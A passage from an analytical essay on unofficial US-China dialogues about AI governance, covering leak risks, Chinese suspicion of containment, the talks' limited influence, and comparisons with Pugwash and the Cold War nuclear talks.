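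Leaks of technical knowledge are just as possible in unofficial talks as in the official ones Blumenthal worried about, particularly if engineers attend. Guest and colleagues warn that knowledge of how to build stronger models could speed up AI development and leave less time for safety work. It could also reach more developers, making it more likely that one of them behaves recklessly. They advise organisers to set rules against sharing technical details and to invite people who will follow those rules. Choosing subjects that reveal little about a model's abilities would also help.

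Organisers also have to worry about suspicion, justified or not. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began technical exchanges in the 1990s, and the United States ended them in 1998 amid a congressional committee's allegations of Chinese spying. A similar accusation against one AI dialogue could make universities and companies reluctant to send people to any of them.

Americans sometimes describe the benefits of talking in ways that would worry a Chinese security official. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, asked in July 2026 how the United States could understand Chinese vulnerabilities without official talks, "much less how to exploit it?"

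### The Chinese suspicion

The most common Chinese objection concerns American motives. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, who has taken part in Track II talks on AI, told Reuters before the May summit that China hoped Washington would "appropriately distinguish between AI governance and technological containment" (*Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*, carried by Republic World). A Chinese state media opinion article cited by Kimmel was blunter, accusing the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

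American proposals give this suspicion some support. McGuire has written that an AI agreement should "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI," along with modest constraints on the United States. In an interview before the summit, Chan argued that Washington should shape the rules to "prevent China from defining the terms of AI governance on its own." Neither McGuire nor Chan was hiding a plan to hold China back, but a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that safety and competition are hard to separate in Washington.

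Proposals from outside government face the same problem. When American AI companies called in September 2026 for a global agreement to slow the most advanced AI development, the idea was poorly received in China, according to NPR. A pause that seems fair to the leading company can seem unfair to one that is behind, even if it would make both safer. Kimmel thinks Beijing may also see proposals for a training pause or declarations of computing power as covert containment.

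MacCarthy and Schonander would answer the objection by leaving limits on Chinese AI out of the talks. They also warn against using the talks to press China to restrict open-source models, which make up nearly all Chinese models and are central to China's hopes of spreading its technology. Leaving out these subjects would make an official exchange more acceptable to Beijing, but it would also exclude some measures that people worried about extreme risks want most, such as controls on releasing dangerous models.

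Prominent Chinese experts have asked for talks despite the suspicion. AI Safety in China reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January 2026 for the official AI dialogue to resume. In Munich the following month, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. They may want talks partly to make American policy more predictable, a subject Chinese Track II participants discussed on a Tsinghua podcast that May. One segment listed in CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust* (2026) is about whether Track II is "merely talking," so Chinese participants have evidently heard that complaint too.

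### Influence without government backing

Scott Kennedy, whose economic dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies also covers AI, told NPR that Track II talks give people in policy circles a "road map" of how the other side might act and respond. In his view, the talks can buy time and prepare for new contacts, but they can't replace leadership, which he thought was missing in September 2026. Sacks wanted the two governments to signal at a high level that they needed to work together on AI safety, cyberattacks and biological risks.

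Kyle Chan, who takes part in the unofficial Brookings dialogue, made a similar point about China at the October event. He said that official dialogue mattered because it brought "buy-in from Beijing" and approval from top leaders. Without that approval, a Chinese expert may have a frank discussion in Munich but be unable to act on it at home.

R. David Edelman accepts that Track II talks can never claim more access than official ones. In the Brookings podcast from Geneva, he said they should contribute better ideas than governments would otherwise have. That is easier to defend than the claim that the dialogues produce agreements, but harder to test, since nobody can know what officials would have thought of by themselves.

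Governments can back unofficial dialogues without saying so publicly. In early November 2023, a week before the Woodside summit, about half a dozen senior retired American officers met retired Chinese officers in Beijing. The Americans included Curtis Scaparrotti, a former NATO commander, and Michael Rogers, a former director of the National Security Agency. The Wire China (2024) reported that Pentagon and White House officials had asked the Americans to sound out the Chinese side. This report appeared more than two years before Sarah Beran described using Track II to float ideas about military talks, so it gives her account some independent support, although she may have had a different dialogue in mind.

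The retired officers had an audience in government that wanted a specific question answered. AI experts may not always have one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has a single institution that can test models, has authority over national security, understands industrial policy and coordinates diplomacy. This gives outside experts more to contribute but makes it less clear whom they should brief. An official with authority over talks with China may not understand why a test result matters, and one who does may lack that authority.

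### Academic studies and the Cold War comparison

Research on Track II offers only limited help in judging the AI dialogues. Guest and colleagues draw on two handbooks by experienced practitioners, one by Jones and one by Burgess and Burgess, which recommend joint problem-solving, trusted facilitators and funding that neither side considers biased. But they point out that the handbooks mainly concern violent conflicts, often between groups within a country. Methods that help end such conflicts may not help laboratories compare tests.

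In 2014, the Institute for Defense Analyses studied US-China nuclear dialogues and found that they became valuable only with continuous engagement. The dialogues added modestly and slowly to American understanding of China's intentions, helped train future officials, and kept people in contact when official channels froze. A later review by RAND, an American research organisation, found that mistrust between the two countries was stifling the effects of Track 1.5 and Track II talks, but still recommended a new Track II effort on long-term coexistence.

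According to Roberts, both organisations had at some point convened meetings in the nuclear series, as had Santoro's employer, the Pacific Forum. People who ran or attended dialogues therefore produced much of the American evidence on whether dialogues work. Their evidence still has value, since participants know what happened and IDA did not claim great success for the dialogues. But an independent comparison would also have to examine similar periods or problems without a dialogue.

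Supporters of AI talks often cite the Cold War as an encouraging example. Edelman notes that the Americans and Soviets could discuss vital security interests despite their rivalry. The closest precedent for the scientists' AI meetings is the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and where scientists from the two blocs discussed nuclear arms control. Guest and colleagues cite research suggesting that international networks of experts helped countries cooperate on arms control. They also cite the historians Kraft and Sachse, who found that the scientists couldn't set aside their national loyalties, but that their belief in a shared scientific community helped maintain goodwill during hostile periods.

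Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom critics considered sympathetic to communism. The Johnson administration avoided engaging with it for fear of political attack. AI dialogues could likewise lose credibility and official access if Americans come to see them as friendly to Beijing, however careful the participants are. The Soviet scientists in Pugwash also had closer ties to their government than the Americans did, much as Chinese AI experts do today.

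The comparison is weaker on the technology itself. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so two governments could agree to limit them. Companies build most advanced AI, and as Edelman says, no state has a monopoly on it. A scientist who convinced Moscow and Washington about nuclear weapons had reached the people who controlled them, but with AI, a scientist would also have to convince companies in California and Hangzhou. Everyone also knew what a nuclear explosion did, whereas experts still disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control.

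The US-China nuclear series is a closer comparison because it involved the same two countries, and it is less encouraging. Chinese participants argued that official talks on strategic stability made little sense while the American arsenal was so much larger. Kimmel expects China to be similarly reluctant on AI as long as it sees itself as behind. If so, the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models might make Beijing more willing to discuss limits and Washington more worried about accepting them.
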